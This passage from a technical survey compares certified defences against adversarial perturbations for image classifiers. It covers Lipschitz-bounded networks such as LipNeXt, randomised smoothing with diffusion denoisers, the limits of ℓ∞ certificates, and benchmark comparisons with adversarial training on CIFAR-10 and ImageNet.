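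In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built the largest network of this kind, with up to two billion parameters. They combined manifold optimisation with a convolution-free architecture. They proved that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign, so they used shifts directly.

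Each block of LipNeXt works as follows:

- It adds a learned number for each position, so that later layers can tell positions apart.
- An orthogonal matrix R mixes the channels.
- A quarter of the channels shift by one pixel, a sixteenth in each of four directions.
- The transpose of R undoes the first mixing, and another orthogonal matrix mixes the channels again.
- Three quarters of the resulting channels are replaced by their absolute values.

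No step can increase the distance between two inputs, so the block has a constant of at most 1. Before the final pooling, only the shifts move information between positions. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2% without them, and to 79.0% when every channel was shifted.

Large networks train with small steps, so the optimiser can approximate the exponential of a small matrix A by I + A + A²/2, which takes much less computation. When A is below the size limit for this shortcut, the approximate matrix lengthens a vector by at most about two parts in ten million. These errors add up over thousands of steps, so the optimiser resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data.

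LipNeXt also trains stably with 16-bit numbers, whereas LiResNet sometimes overflowed on ImageNet. On a machine with eight H100 processors, one pass through ImageNet took 17.8 minutes for LipNeXt with two billion parameters. Lai and colleagues' BRONet, with 86 million parameters, took 10.5 minutes.

### Model size and generated data on CIFAR-10

The next table compares LipNeXt with earlier networks on CIFAR-10. Cayley and AOL are earlier parameterised networks. The last two columns give certified accuracy at two ℓ2 radii, and all accuracies are percentages.

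| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | no | 74.6 | 61.4 | 32.1 |
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 49.0 |
| LiResNet | 83 million | no | 81.0 | 69.8 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 |
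| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 |

At similar size and without generated images, LipNeXt is only slightly better than BRONet at 36/255, so its design alone explains little of the final result. The generated images come from a diffusion model, and Lai and colleagues used 4 million of them for BRONet, 80 times as many as in the original training set.

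For the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt, the extra data added an estimated 3.2 points of clean accuracy and 6.0 points of certified accuracy at 36/255. Doubling the network's size then added 4.5 and 2.5 points, so size contributed more to clean accuracy and data more to certified accuracy. The gap in certified accuracy was larger at 108/255, where the data added 11.6 points and the extra parameters added 0.9.

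The effects of network size and training data also depend on each other. Without generated images, increasing the network from 64 to 256 million parameters lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson report that even larger networks gained clean accuracy but lost certified accuracy, which they attribute to overfitting on a small dataset.

### Results on ImageNet

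LiResNet was the first network to give non-statistical certificates on ImageNet, according to Hu, Zou and colleagues. The table shows progress since then at a radius of 36/255.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 86 million | no | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
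| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% |

The largest LipNeXt beats BRONet by 3.6 points of certified accuracy when neither uses generated images. BRONet with 2 million generated images comes within 0.5 points, using less than a twentieth of the parameters, although its clean accuracy is 4.7 points lower. LipNeXt has no ImageNet result with generated data, so it is unclear whether combining the two would give the full gain from each.

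Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained separate networks for a radius of 1, because radii of 36/255 and 1 require very different margins. In each case, they trained with radii up to 1.5 times the test radius. The two-billion-parameter network trained for radius 1 has 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for LiResNet. The network trained for 36/255 has 57.0% clean accuracy, 16 points higher, so that figure and the 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1 come from different networks.

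Larger networks would probably raise certified accuracy further. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson widened a 32-block network in four steps, roughly doubling its parameters each time. Each step raised certified accuracy at radius 1 by 1.6 to 2.0 points, and together they raised it from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding depth helped less, and going from 64 to 128 blocks did not raise certified accuracy.

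### Fast certificates at small radii

Once the network's constant is known, computing a certificate takes one forward pass, a subtraction and a division. Hu, Zou and colleagues certified all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in less than a minute, whereas voting over noisy copies typically takes 100,000 passes for a single image. The certificate also involves no sampling, so it has no statistical error.

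The main limitation is the small radii. One BRONet trained on ImageNet without generated images certifies 37.6% of images at a radius of 36/255, 27.9% at 72/255 and 19.6% at 108/255. A change of length 36/255, spread evenly over all 150,528 values of an ImageNet image, alters each value by less than a tenth of a brightness step, and a change of length 1 alters each by about two thirds of a step.

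These certificates are a poor substitute for certified training against ℓ∞ changes. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of about 0.43, slightly more than 108/255, to cover all ℓ∞ changes of up to 2/255. The largest LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of images at 108/255, even when trained with generated data, while the best networks trained on interval bounds certify about 65% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 without such data. LipNeXt does have higher clean accuracy, at 92.7% compared with about 80% for those networks.

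## Certificates from voting over noisy copies

Networks with limited sensitivity need special layers and certify only small ℓ2 radii on ImageNet. Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over a network's predictions on many noisy copies of an image, works with any network and certifies much larger radii. However, each certificate takes thousands of network evaluations and has a small chance of being false, and clean accuracy falls as the noise grows.

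### The smoothed classifier

Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g is defined as

g(x) = the class that f returns most often on x + noise.

Each number in the noise is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee for g. Suppose f returns one class on at least a share p of the noisy copies of x, and p is above one half. Then g returns that class for every input within an ℓ2 distance of

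radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.90, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. Raising p to 0.99 increases the radius to 1.16.

The guarantee applies to the vote g, not to the network f. A change much smaller than 0.64 may still flip the network's answer on a single copy of the image, so an operator who certifies the vote but runs the network only once per image to save time has no guarantee.

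The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. An ImageNet image has 150,528 numbers, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 0.5 × √150,528, or about 194, while certified radii are around 1. Cohen and colleagues suggest that large random changes drown out small adversarial ones.

### The worst possible base classifier

The proof assumes nothing about f except that it returns class A on a share p of the noisy copies of x. Of all the base classifiers with this property, the proof must find the one that would lose the most votes for A if an attacker moved x by δ.

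The noisy copies form a cloud around x, and the attack moves the whole cloud by δ. This makes points far along δ much more common and points on the opposite side rarer. The worst classifier therefore returns a class other than A where the increase is greatest. Its decision boundary is a plane perpendicular to δ. Because A has share p before the move, this plane lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x.

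After the attack, the centre of the cloud is closer to this plane by the length of δ, written ‖δ‖. The share of votes for A is then

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

In the example with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.90, a change of length 0.3 leaves A with at least 75% of the votes. At length 0.64, the plane passes through the centre of the cloud and A's share falls to 50%. No other classifier with the same p gives A a smaller share than the one split by this plane, so A wins the vote for every change shorter than 0.64.

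The radius is also the largest that can be proved from p alone, because the worst classifier with that p changes its answer just beyond it. Earlier guarantees for the same vote gave smaller radii. A real network is usually not the worst case, so its vote may be stable well beyond the certified radius.

### Counting votes and abstaining

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certificate relies on a sample of votes. Cohen and colleagues use the following procedure:

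- Run f on 100 noisy copies and pick the class with the most votes.
- Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
- Compute a lower confidence bound on p that is too high with a probability of at most α, usually 0.001.
- If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

If 90,000 of the 100,000 votes agree, the lower bound is about 0.897, and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.63 instead of 0.64. If 900 of 1,000 agree, the radius is only about 0.56.

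The procedure can issue a false certificate if the sample contains unusually many votes for the winning class. The probability of this is at most 0.1% for each image, so certifying 10,000 images would produce at most ten false certificates on average.

The number of votes also caps the radius. Even if all n votes agree, the lower bound on p is only α^(1/n). With 100,000 votes and α = 0.001, this is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. The cap rises very slowly with more votes:

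| Unanimous votes | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

A stricter error probability has a much smaller effect. Reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the cap for 100,000 votes only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

Predicting a class takes fewer votes than certifying a radius. Cohen and colleagues predict with a statistical test that abstains when the vote counts for the top two classes are too close to separate. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the test abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 votes per image, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. A prediction from 100 votes took 0.15 seconds, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate from 100,000 votes.

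An attacker can exploit abstention. In the example with a radius of 0.64, a change of length 0.6 could lower the winning class to 53% of the votes. That class would still win with unlimited votes, but 100 votes can't reliably distinguish 53% from 47%, so the classifier would often abstain. The certificate rules out a different answer within the radius, but it doesn't rule out abstention when the sample of votes is small.

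### More noise, larger radii and lower accuracy

The radius is proportional to σ, but more noise also hides more of the image. A network trained only on clean images usually fails on noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with the same level of noise. The table shows the noise level that certified the most ImageNet images at each radius.

| ℓ2 radius | Best σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
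|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Past some point, adding noise causes a net loss of certificates. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers at noise levels σ from 0.12 to 3. Over that range, the average certified radius of correctly classified images rose from 0.34 to 1.80. But when misclassified images counted as zero, the average peaked at about 0.5, for σ between 0.5 and 1, and fell to 0.32 at σ = 3.

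Later training methods improved these results without changing the certificate. By 2022 the best of them certified 57% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, compared with 49% for plain training on noise.

### Removing the noise before classifying

The base classifier can include a denoiser, a network that removes noise before a second network classifies the image. The theorem still applies because the two networks together form f. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) uses a diffusion model as its denoiser, an image generator trained to recover images from many levels of noise.

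A diffusion model takes as input an image scaled by √α plus noise scaled by √(1 − α), where α is the share of the original signal that remains. The method finds the α at which the ratio of noise to signal matches σ. For σ = 0.5 on the usual 0-to-1 scale, α is 0.5, because the diffusion model's scale runs from −1 to 1, which doubles the noise. The method then scales the noisy image, runs the denoiser once and passes the result to the classifier.

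Diffusion models normally generate an image over many steps, but Carlini and colleagues found that one step usually worked better here. The multi-step process adds fresh noise at each step and can introduce sharp details that were not in the original. A single step gives a blurrier but more faithful image.

They used a classifier with 88.6% accuracy on clean ImageNet images and trained neither network further. With 10,000 votes per image, they certified 71.1% of 1,000 test images at radius 0.5 and 54.3% at radius 1.0. Clean accuracy was 82.8% for the first result and 77.1% for the second, which used more noise.

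| Noise level | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros occur because 10,000 votes at σ = 0.25 cannot certify a radius above 0.80 for any image, even if every vote agrees. Smoothing lowers clean accuracy by 5.8 points at this noise level and by 28.6 points at σ = 1.0.

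These results are much stronger than the best deterministic ones, which certify about 41% of ImageNet images at a radius of only 0.14. The classifier seems to explain more of the improvement than the diffusion model does. In *DiffSmooth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained the same type of large classifier directly on noisy images. Without a denoiser, it had 82.0% clean accuracy and certified 70.2% of images at radius 0.5 and 51.8% at radius 1.0, close to the results with the diffusion model. When they combined the diffusion model with a much smaller ResNet-50, the combination certified only 49.0% at radius 0.5. The denoiser's main advantage is that an existing classifier needs no training on noise.

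### Correcting the denoiser's mistakes

A denoised image still differs from the original, in proportion to the error in the denoiser's estimate of the noise. The classifier therefore receives images unlike those it was trained on, which is called covariate shift. The shift grows with σ because more noise allows larger errors in the estimate.

Zhang and colleagues addressed this by adding a second, smaller amount of noise after denoising. They classified 21 noisy copies of each denoised image with a network trained on noisy images, averaged its class probabilities and counted the result as one vote. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet to 77.2% at radius 0.5 and 63.2% at radius 1.0.

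The additional classifications take less time than the denoising. For 10,000 noisy copies of one ImageNet image, denoising took 553 seconds and classification with a ResNet-50 took 11. Classifying 21 versions of every copy instead of one would add about 220 seconds, or 39%, to the total.

In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) instead train the classifier on denoised images that are harder to classify. For each training image, they draw random noise, adjust it by one gradient step to increase the classification loss, add it to the image, denoise the result and train on it. This resembles adversarial training, except that the attack changes the noise. Certification still uses ordinary random noise, so the theorem applies as before.

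The next table compares the ImageNet results. Each row combines several classifiers because it uses the best noise level for each radius. The clean accuracy in each row is the highest among those classifiers.

| Method | Test images | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoising, 2022 | 1,000 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
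| Second dose of noise, 2023 | 500 | 83.8% | 77.2% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 37.6% | 24.8% |
| Training on the worst noise, 2025 | 100 | 79% | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues describe their results as a new state of the art, but on ImageNet they compared them only with the 2022 method. The 2023 method certified more images than theirs at radius 0.5. Their 2025 figures are higher at larger radii, but by at most about four points, and a sample of 100 images has a standard error of four to five points. Their method uses a smaller classifier, with 87 million parameters, so it may achieve similar robustness with less computation.

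The evidence from CIFAR-10 is clearer because the comparison uses the same classifier design and 500 images. Training on the worst noise certified 54.6% of images at radius 0.75 and 46.6% at radius 1.0, compared with 48.8% and 42.8% for training on random denoised images.

### Guiding the denoiser with the original image

Standard denoising reconstructs the image from one noisy copy. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) use the original image repeatedly during denoising. The process starts from pure noise, and each step moves the denoiser's current estimate slightly towards the original and adds fresh noise.

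Each time the method uses the original input, an attacker gains some influence over the result. The method tracks this influence with tools from differential privacy, which measures how much one input can affect a random output, and stops the guidance when the total reaches a set limit. The total influence is then no greater than that of a single noisy copy with noise level σ, so the usual radius formula applies.

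On 250 ImageNet images, the method helped only when the noise was heavy. At σ = 1.5, a version that took one final denoising step after the guidance raised clean accuracy from 55.2% to 60.0%. It also raised the share of images classified correctly without abstaining from 38.4% to 44.8%. At σ = 1.0, that share fell slightly, from 62.0% to 61.2%. Shpilevskiy and colleagues report certified accuracy only at radius zero, so the experiment does not establish a gain at any useful radius.

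### A different noise level for each image

Some images remain recognisable under heavy noise and others do not, so a single σ suits few of them well. Simply choosing the best σ for each image would break the proof, because an attacker who alters the image might also change which σ is chosen.

In *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Jeong and Shin (2023) start with the largest noise level and accept its answer only if the vote is confident enough. Otherwise, they try the next smaller level. To certify the answer, they must also show that no small change to the input could make a skipped level confident in a different class. In one comparison, this cascade and a retrained denoiser raised clean accuracy from 30.6% to 72.5% and certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from 12.6% to 14.1%.

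Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, use one smoothed classifier to choose σ and another to choose the class. The choice of σ is guaranteed to stay the same within one radius, and the class at that σ within another. The final answer is certified within the smaller radius, and the two error probabilities add up. The proofs have been formalised in Lean, a proof-checking language. Certifying an image takes about 60% longer than with a fixed σ.

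| ImageNet classifier | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Cascade | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Chosen σ | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The method of Sun and colleagues beats the cascade at radii from 0.5 to 1.5, but a fixed σ of 0.5 does better than both. The method beats that fixed σ only at radius 2.0, which the fixed σ cannot certify because 10,000 votes cap its radius at 1.6. Choosing σ for each image therefore extends the range of radii that one classifier can certify, but lowers certified accuracy at smaller radii.

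*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes another attempt to reduce the number of votes, which replaces much of the sampling with a calculation that passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network. The paper reports certification almost ten times faster than standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The calculation depends on a model of how the network behaves near the image, which the voting theorem does not need.

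### Weak protection against ℓ∞ changes

Converting an ℓ2 radius to ℓ∞ divides it by √d, where d is the number of input values, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 covers an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 but little more. After fine-tuning the classifier, Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of CIFAR-10 images at ℓ2 radius 0.5, with 91.2% clean accuracy. The best networks trained on interval bounds have a similar certified share at ℓ∞ radius 2/255 but only about 80% clean accuracy, although they do not use a classifier pretrained on a larger dataset.

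Smoothing falls behind interval-bound training at larger ℓ∞ budgets. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 requires a radius of about 1.75. The best certified accuracy Zhang and colleagues list at that radius is 27.0%, compared with about 35% for networks trained on interval bounds. On ImageNet, √d is 388, so a budget of 2/255 requires a radius of about 3.0, and 8/255 requires 12.2. With 100,000 votes, a radius of 12.2 would need σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white.

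Other kinds of noise cannot avoid this problem. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, considered any noise that makes every base classifier robust within an ℓp radius of ε, for p above 2. They proved that in 99% of the pixels, the average squared noise must be at least proportional to

d^(1 − 2/p) × ε².

For ℓ∞, the exponent is 1, so the typical size of the noise in each pixel must grow in proportion to ε√d.

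Two other papers from 2020 reached similar conclusions. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* shows that if the noise is independent and identically distributed across pixels, no distribution gives a certified radius that scales substantially better with d than normal noise does. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* proves that no method using only the probability of the winning class can certify useful accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius above the order of 1/√d. This second result does not rule out doing so with methods that use more information about the base classifier.

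High resolution can compensate for part of the extra noise because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, larger images remain recognisable under more noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 image gives a 56 × 56 image with a quarter of the noise, so the larger image can tolerate four times the σ. The ℓ2 radius then grows fourfold, but so does √d, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. Higher resolution therefore need not make ℓ∞ certificates worse, but this argument gives no reason to expect it to improve them.

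*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a limit on the ℓ2 radius for symmetric noise. The limit is 5/√d times the radius of a ball that holds a given share of the noise. For normal noise in high dimensions, that ball has a radius of about σ√d, so the dimension cancels and the limit is about 5σ. Dimension therefore matters less for ℓ2 certificates than the factor 5/√d may suggest.

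### Some classes lose much more accuracy

Average accuracy hides large differences between classes. Mohapatra and colleagues measured the clean accuracy of smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers for each class, with base classifiers trained on the same level of noise.

| Noise level | Least accurate class | Most accurate class |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% |
| σ = 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% |
| σ = 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% |
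| σ = 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% |
| σ = 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% |

In one comparison, accuracy on cats fell from 67% at σ = 0.12 to 22% at σ = 1.00, where accuracy on ships was still 68%. An ordinary network's accuracy already ranged from 78% to 96% across the ten classes without smoothing, but smoothing made the differences much larger.

Mohapatra and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the region the base classifier assigns to each class. If a class occupies a small region surrounded by others, noise often moves an image out of it and the class loses the vote. The region therefore shrinks as σ grows, and they prove that a bounded region eventually disappears. Classes with more open regions can gain the lost space.

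Smoothing can make a classifier much more accurate on some classes than on others, and training on noisy images reduces this problem but does not remove it. When Mohapatra and colleagues applied smoothing with σ = 0.5 to a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, one class had 98% accuracy and more than three quarters of the classes had 0%. They also constructed datasets on which training with noise biases even the best possible classifier for the noisy data toward one class.

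*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) calls the gap a serious fairness issue that researchers must address before smoothing is fully usable in practice. The measurements predate diffusion denoising, which keeps more images recognisable at the same σ and might narrow the gap. Denoising could also introduce a bias, since Jeong and Shin found that diffusion models can be overconfident and reconstruct a particular class because of the background.

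## Clean accuracy compared with empirical defences

The clean accuracy lost to certification is best measured against an empirically defended network rather than an undefended one, because adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, without guaranteeing robustness. The difference is less than one percentage point on handwritten digits at the usual ℓ∞ budgets, but 30 points or more on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. At small ℓ2 radii, the best certified networks are almost as accurate as empirically defended ones.

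### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison requires training both networks on the same images, with the same architecture, for the same norm and radius. If one network also learns from generated images or starts from a classifier pretrained on a larger dataset, the other should too. The comparison should report each network's clean accuracy, attack-tested accuracy (100% minus the attack error) and certified accuracy. CTBENCH, the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, comes closest to this standard.

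Researchers often compare one network's certified accuracy with another's attack-tested accuracy. For example, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues describe certified guarantees as generally much lower than the robustness of empirical defences in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy and attack-tested accuracy is an upper bound, so the empirical defence's true advantage is at most the difference between them and may even be negative.

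On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the adversarially trained network in CTBENCH has an attack-tested accuracy of 72.41%, compared with 67.69% for MTL-IBP, a gap of less than 5 points. Using MTL-IBP's certified accuracy of 64.41% instead would widen the gap to 8 points. Even the smaller gap doesn't prove which network is more robust, because the verifier could certify almost nothing about the adversarially trained one.

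Comparing one network's certified accuracy with another's accuracy under attack is conclusive only when the certified figure is higher. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, the best IBP network found by Kaulen and colleagues is certified on 94.00% of the test images, while CTBENCH's network trained against PGD classifies 93.83% correctly under attack. The IBP network is therefore more robust on this test set, whatever attacks researchers invent later. But the margin is 17 images in 10,000, which is weak evidence about which training method is better.

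Accuracy figures measured by running attacks can also fall after publication. *RobustBench*, which introduced the leaderboard of the same name, invites outsiders to submit attacks tailored to particular models. One model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. A version of PGD adapted to the model's unusual extra layer then lowered its score to 73.10%, which put it second.

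### Certified and adversarial training in 2023

In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) measured the robustness of every network, including the certified ones, by attacking it with an extended version of AutoAttack. They compared adversarial training with four certified methods: IBP, CROWN-IBP, Wong and Kolter's linear relaxation (which they call COAP) and Fast-IBP, a version of IBP that needs a shorter training schedule. They used a convolutional network for MNIST, a small residual network for CIFAR-10 and a wide residual network for Tiny ImageNet. All methods used the same architecture on a given dataset, except that Fast-IBP added batch normalisation.

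At the main perturbation budgets, networks trained with the best certified method were usually less accurate on clean inputs and easier to attack than adversarially trained networks. Their clean error was higher by up to about 2 percentage points on MNIST, 25 on CIFAR-10 and 35 on Tiny ImageNet, and their error under attack was higher by up to 6, 15 and 20 points respectively.

The next table shows how the results on CIFAR-10 changed with the budget. Each pair gives clean error, then attack error, in rounded percentages.

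| Budget | Adversarial training | Certified training | Certified method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 16 / 38 | 33 / 43 | COAP |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 19 / 51 | 45 / 59 | Fast-IBP |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 24 / 70 | 54 / 68 | Fast-IBP |
| ℓ2, 9/255 | 15 / 22 | 22 / 23 | COAP |
| ℓ2, 36/255 | 15 / 30 | 40 / 45 | COAP |
| ℓ2, 72/255 | 17 / 39 | 57 / 63 | COAP |

The gap in clean error grows with the budget in both norms, from 17 to 30 points for ℓ∞ and from about 7 to 40 for ℓ2. The gap in attack error also grows steadily for ℓ2, but for ℓ∞ it disappears at 8/255, where the certified network was slightly harder to attack.

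COAP, the tightest relaxation in the study, gave the best certified networks for ℓ2 changes on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and for small ℓ∞ changes on CIFAR-10. For ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, it did much worse than the interval methods, with a clean error of about 73%. Whether loose interval bounds train better networks therefore depends on the norm and the size of the change.

MNIST was the main exception to the pattern. Fast-IBP had a lower attack error than adversarial training at every ℓ∞ budget tested. Its advantage grew from 0.4 points at a budget of 0.1 to almost 22 points at 0.4, where its error was 10.4% and that of adversarial training was 32.1%. Its clean error at 0.4 was higher, at 2.4% compared with 0.8% for adversarial training. Adversarial training used only ten attack steps per update, which may have been too few for such a large budget. For ℓ2 changes on MNIST, adversarial training had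 the lower clean error at every radius.

The study probably overstated how much accuracy is lost to certification. De Bartolomeis and colleagues used the settings that each certified method's developers had proposed, and later searches found much better ones. Some methods were also poorly suited to the ℓ2 tests. At a radius of 72/255, CROWN-IBP and Fast-IBP had a clean error of 90%, no better than always predicting the same one of ten equally common classes.

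### Radius, shape and spacing of the data

De Bartolomeis and colleagues then varied one condition at a time to see what widens the gap between COAP and adversarial training. They used CIFAR-10 and an artificial problem in which the two classes lie on two concentric spheres. The spheres had ten dimensions and were usually 20 units apart, and each network had one hidden layer of 100 neurons and was trained on 500 points.

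For both datasets, the gaps in clean error and attack error widened steadily as the ℓ2 radius grew. On the spheres, the greater difficulty of the task at larger radii cannot fully explain this. The spheres are 20 units apart, so a boundary halfway between them would classify every point correctly under any change shorter than 10 units, and most of the experiments used a radius of about 5.

One test of the shape of the perturbation set allowed changes only along a few random orthogonal directions. Adding directions while keeping the maximum length of a change fixed made it more likely that one of them pointed towards the nearest decision boundary. With so few directions, a search along each line finds the worst change almost exactly, so undetected adversarial examples are not a concern.

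The error gap between certified training and empirical defences widened as changes were permitted in more directions. On the spheres, it reached 25 points of clean error and 45 points of robust error. On CIFAR-10, with changes of length up to 2.5, it reached 15 and 5 points. The gap therefore depends on the direction of the permitted changes as well as their size.

The third condition was the distance between the two closest points from different classes. This distance is hard to change in a set of photographs, so the experiment used only the spheres. As the spheres moved closer together, the gap grew to as much as 30 percentage points in clean error and 35 in attack error.

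All three changes also increased the number of unstable neurons, counted over all of training. De Bartolomeis and colleagues suggest that the changes widen the gap through these neurons, because relaxations are loosest for them. But they could not vary the number of unstable neurons while holding everything else fixed, so their evidence for this is correlational.

### What newer methods change

The 2023 study did not include SABR or MTL-IBP, which train on a mixture of attacks and interval bounds. These methods have reduced the gap most at small budgets. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CTBENCH's adversarially trained network has 88.67% clean accuracy and its MTL-IBP network has 78.82%. A SABR network with the same seven-layer architecture, from Kaulen and colleagues' search, reaches 81.96%, about 7 points below the adversarially trained network. The gap in the earlier study was 17 points.

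On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, SABR reaches 40.61% clean accuracy, compared with a published 25.92% for Fast-IBP on the same architecture. If the improvement carried over to the wide residual network that De Bartolomeis and colleagues used, it would close much of their 35-point gap.

Certified training also comes close to adversarial training in accuracy under attack when both networks are small. On MNIST at a budget of 0.1, Mao and colleagues report 98.58% accuracy under attack for TAPS and 98.95% for the best adversarial training method. TAPS is another method that combines attacks with interval bounds. Its network is certified on 98.52% of the images, while the adversarially trained network is certified on almost none. MTL-IBP has 99.18% clean accuracy at the same budget, 0.3 points below ordinary training.

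At larger perturbation budgets, certified training has slightly higher attack-tested accuracy than plain PGD training. On MNIST at 0.3, TAPS reaches 94.66%, compared with 93.83% for PGD. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SABR reaches 36.11%, compared with 35.93% for PGD. The 2023 study also found a near-tie on CIFAR-10 at this budget, using a different architecture and different certified methods.

However, the best empirical defences are much better than plain PGD training on a seven-layer network. The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a much larger network trained with 300 million generated images, has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under attack at 8/255. Its clean accuracy is only 1.5 points below the 95.2% that Mądry and colleagues reported for an undefended network in 2017.

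Loose certificates cannot explain the gap between this model and the certified ones. Kaulen and colleagues retrained published versions of IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP and attacked them at 8/255. The most robust, a SABR network, classified 38.77% of images correctly under attack, so even a perfect verifier could not certify more than that. The empirical defence has gained much more from larger networks and more data than these certified methods have so far.

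### Current results side by side

The table lists strong results for each setting, with accuracies in per cent. A dash marks a figure missing from the comparison. "None" in the third column means that the network learned only from the dataset's own training images.

| Setting | Network | Extra data | Clean | Attack-tested | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | Adversarial, seven layers | none | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 |
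| | MTL-IBP, seven layers | none | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 |
| | SABR after the search, seven layers | none | 81.96 | – | 64.11 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Adversarial, seven layers | none | – | 35.93 | – |
| | MTL-IBP, seven layers | none | 54.28 | 36.02 | 35.41 |
| | SortNet | 10 million generated | 54.75 | – | 41.78 |
| | Adversarial, best on RobustBench | 300 million generated | 93.68 | 73.71 | – |
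| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | Adversarial, small residual network | none | about 85 | 70.2 | – |
| | LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | none | 85.0 | – | 73.2 |
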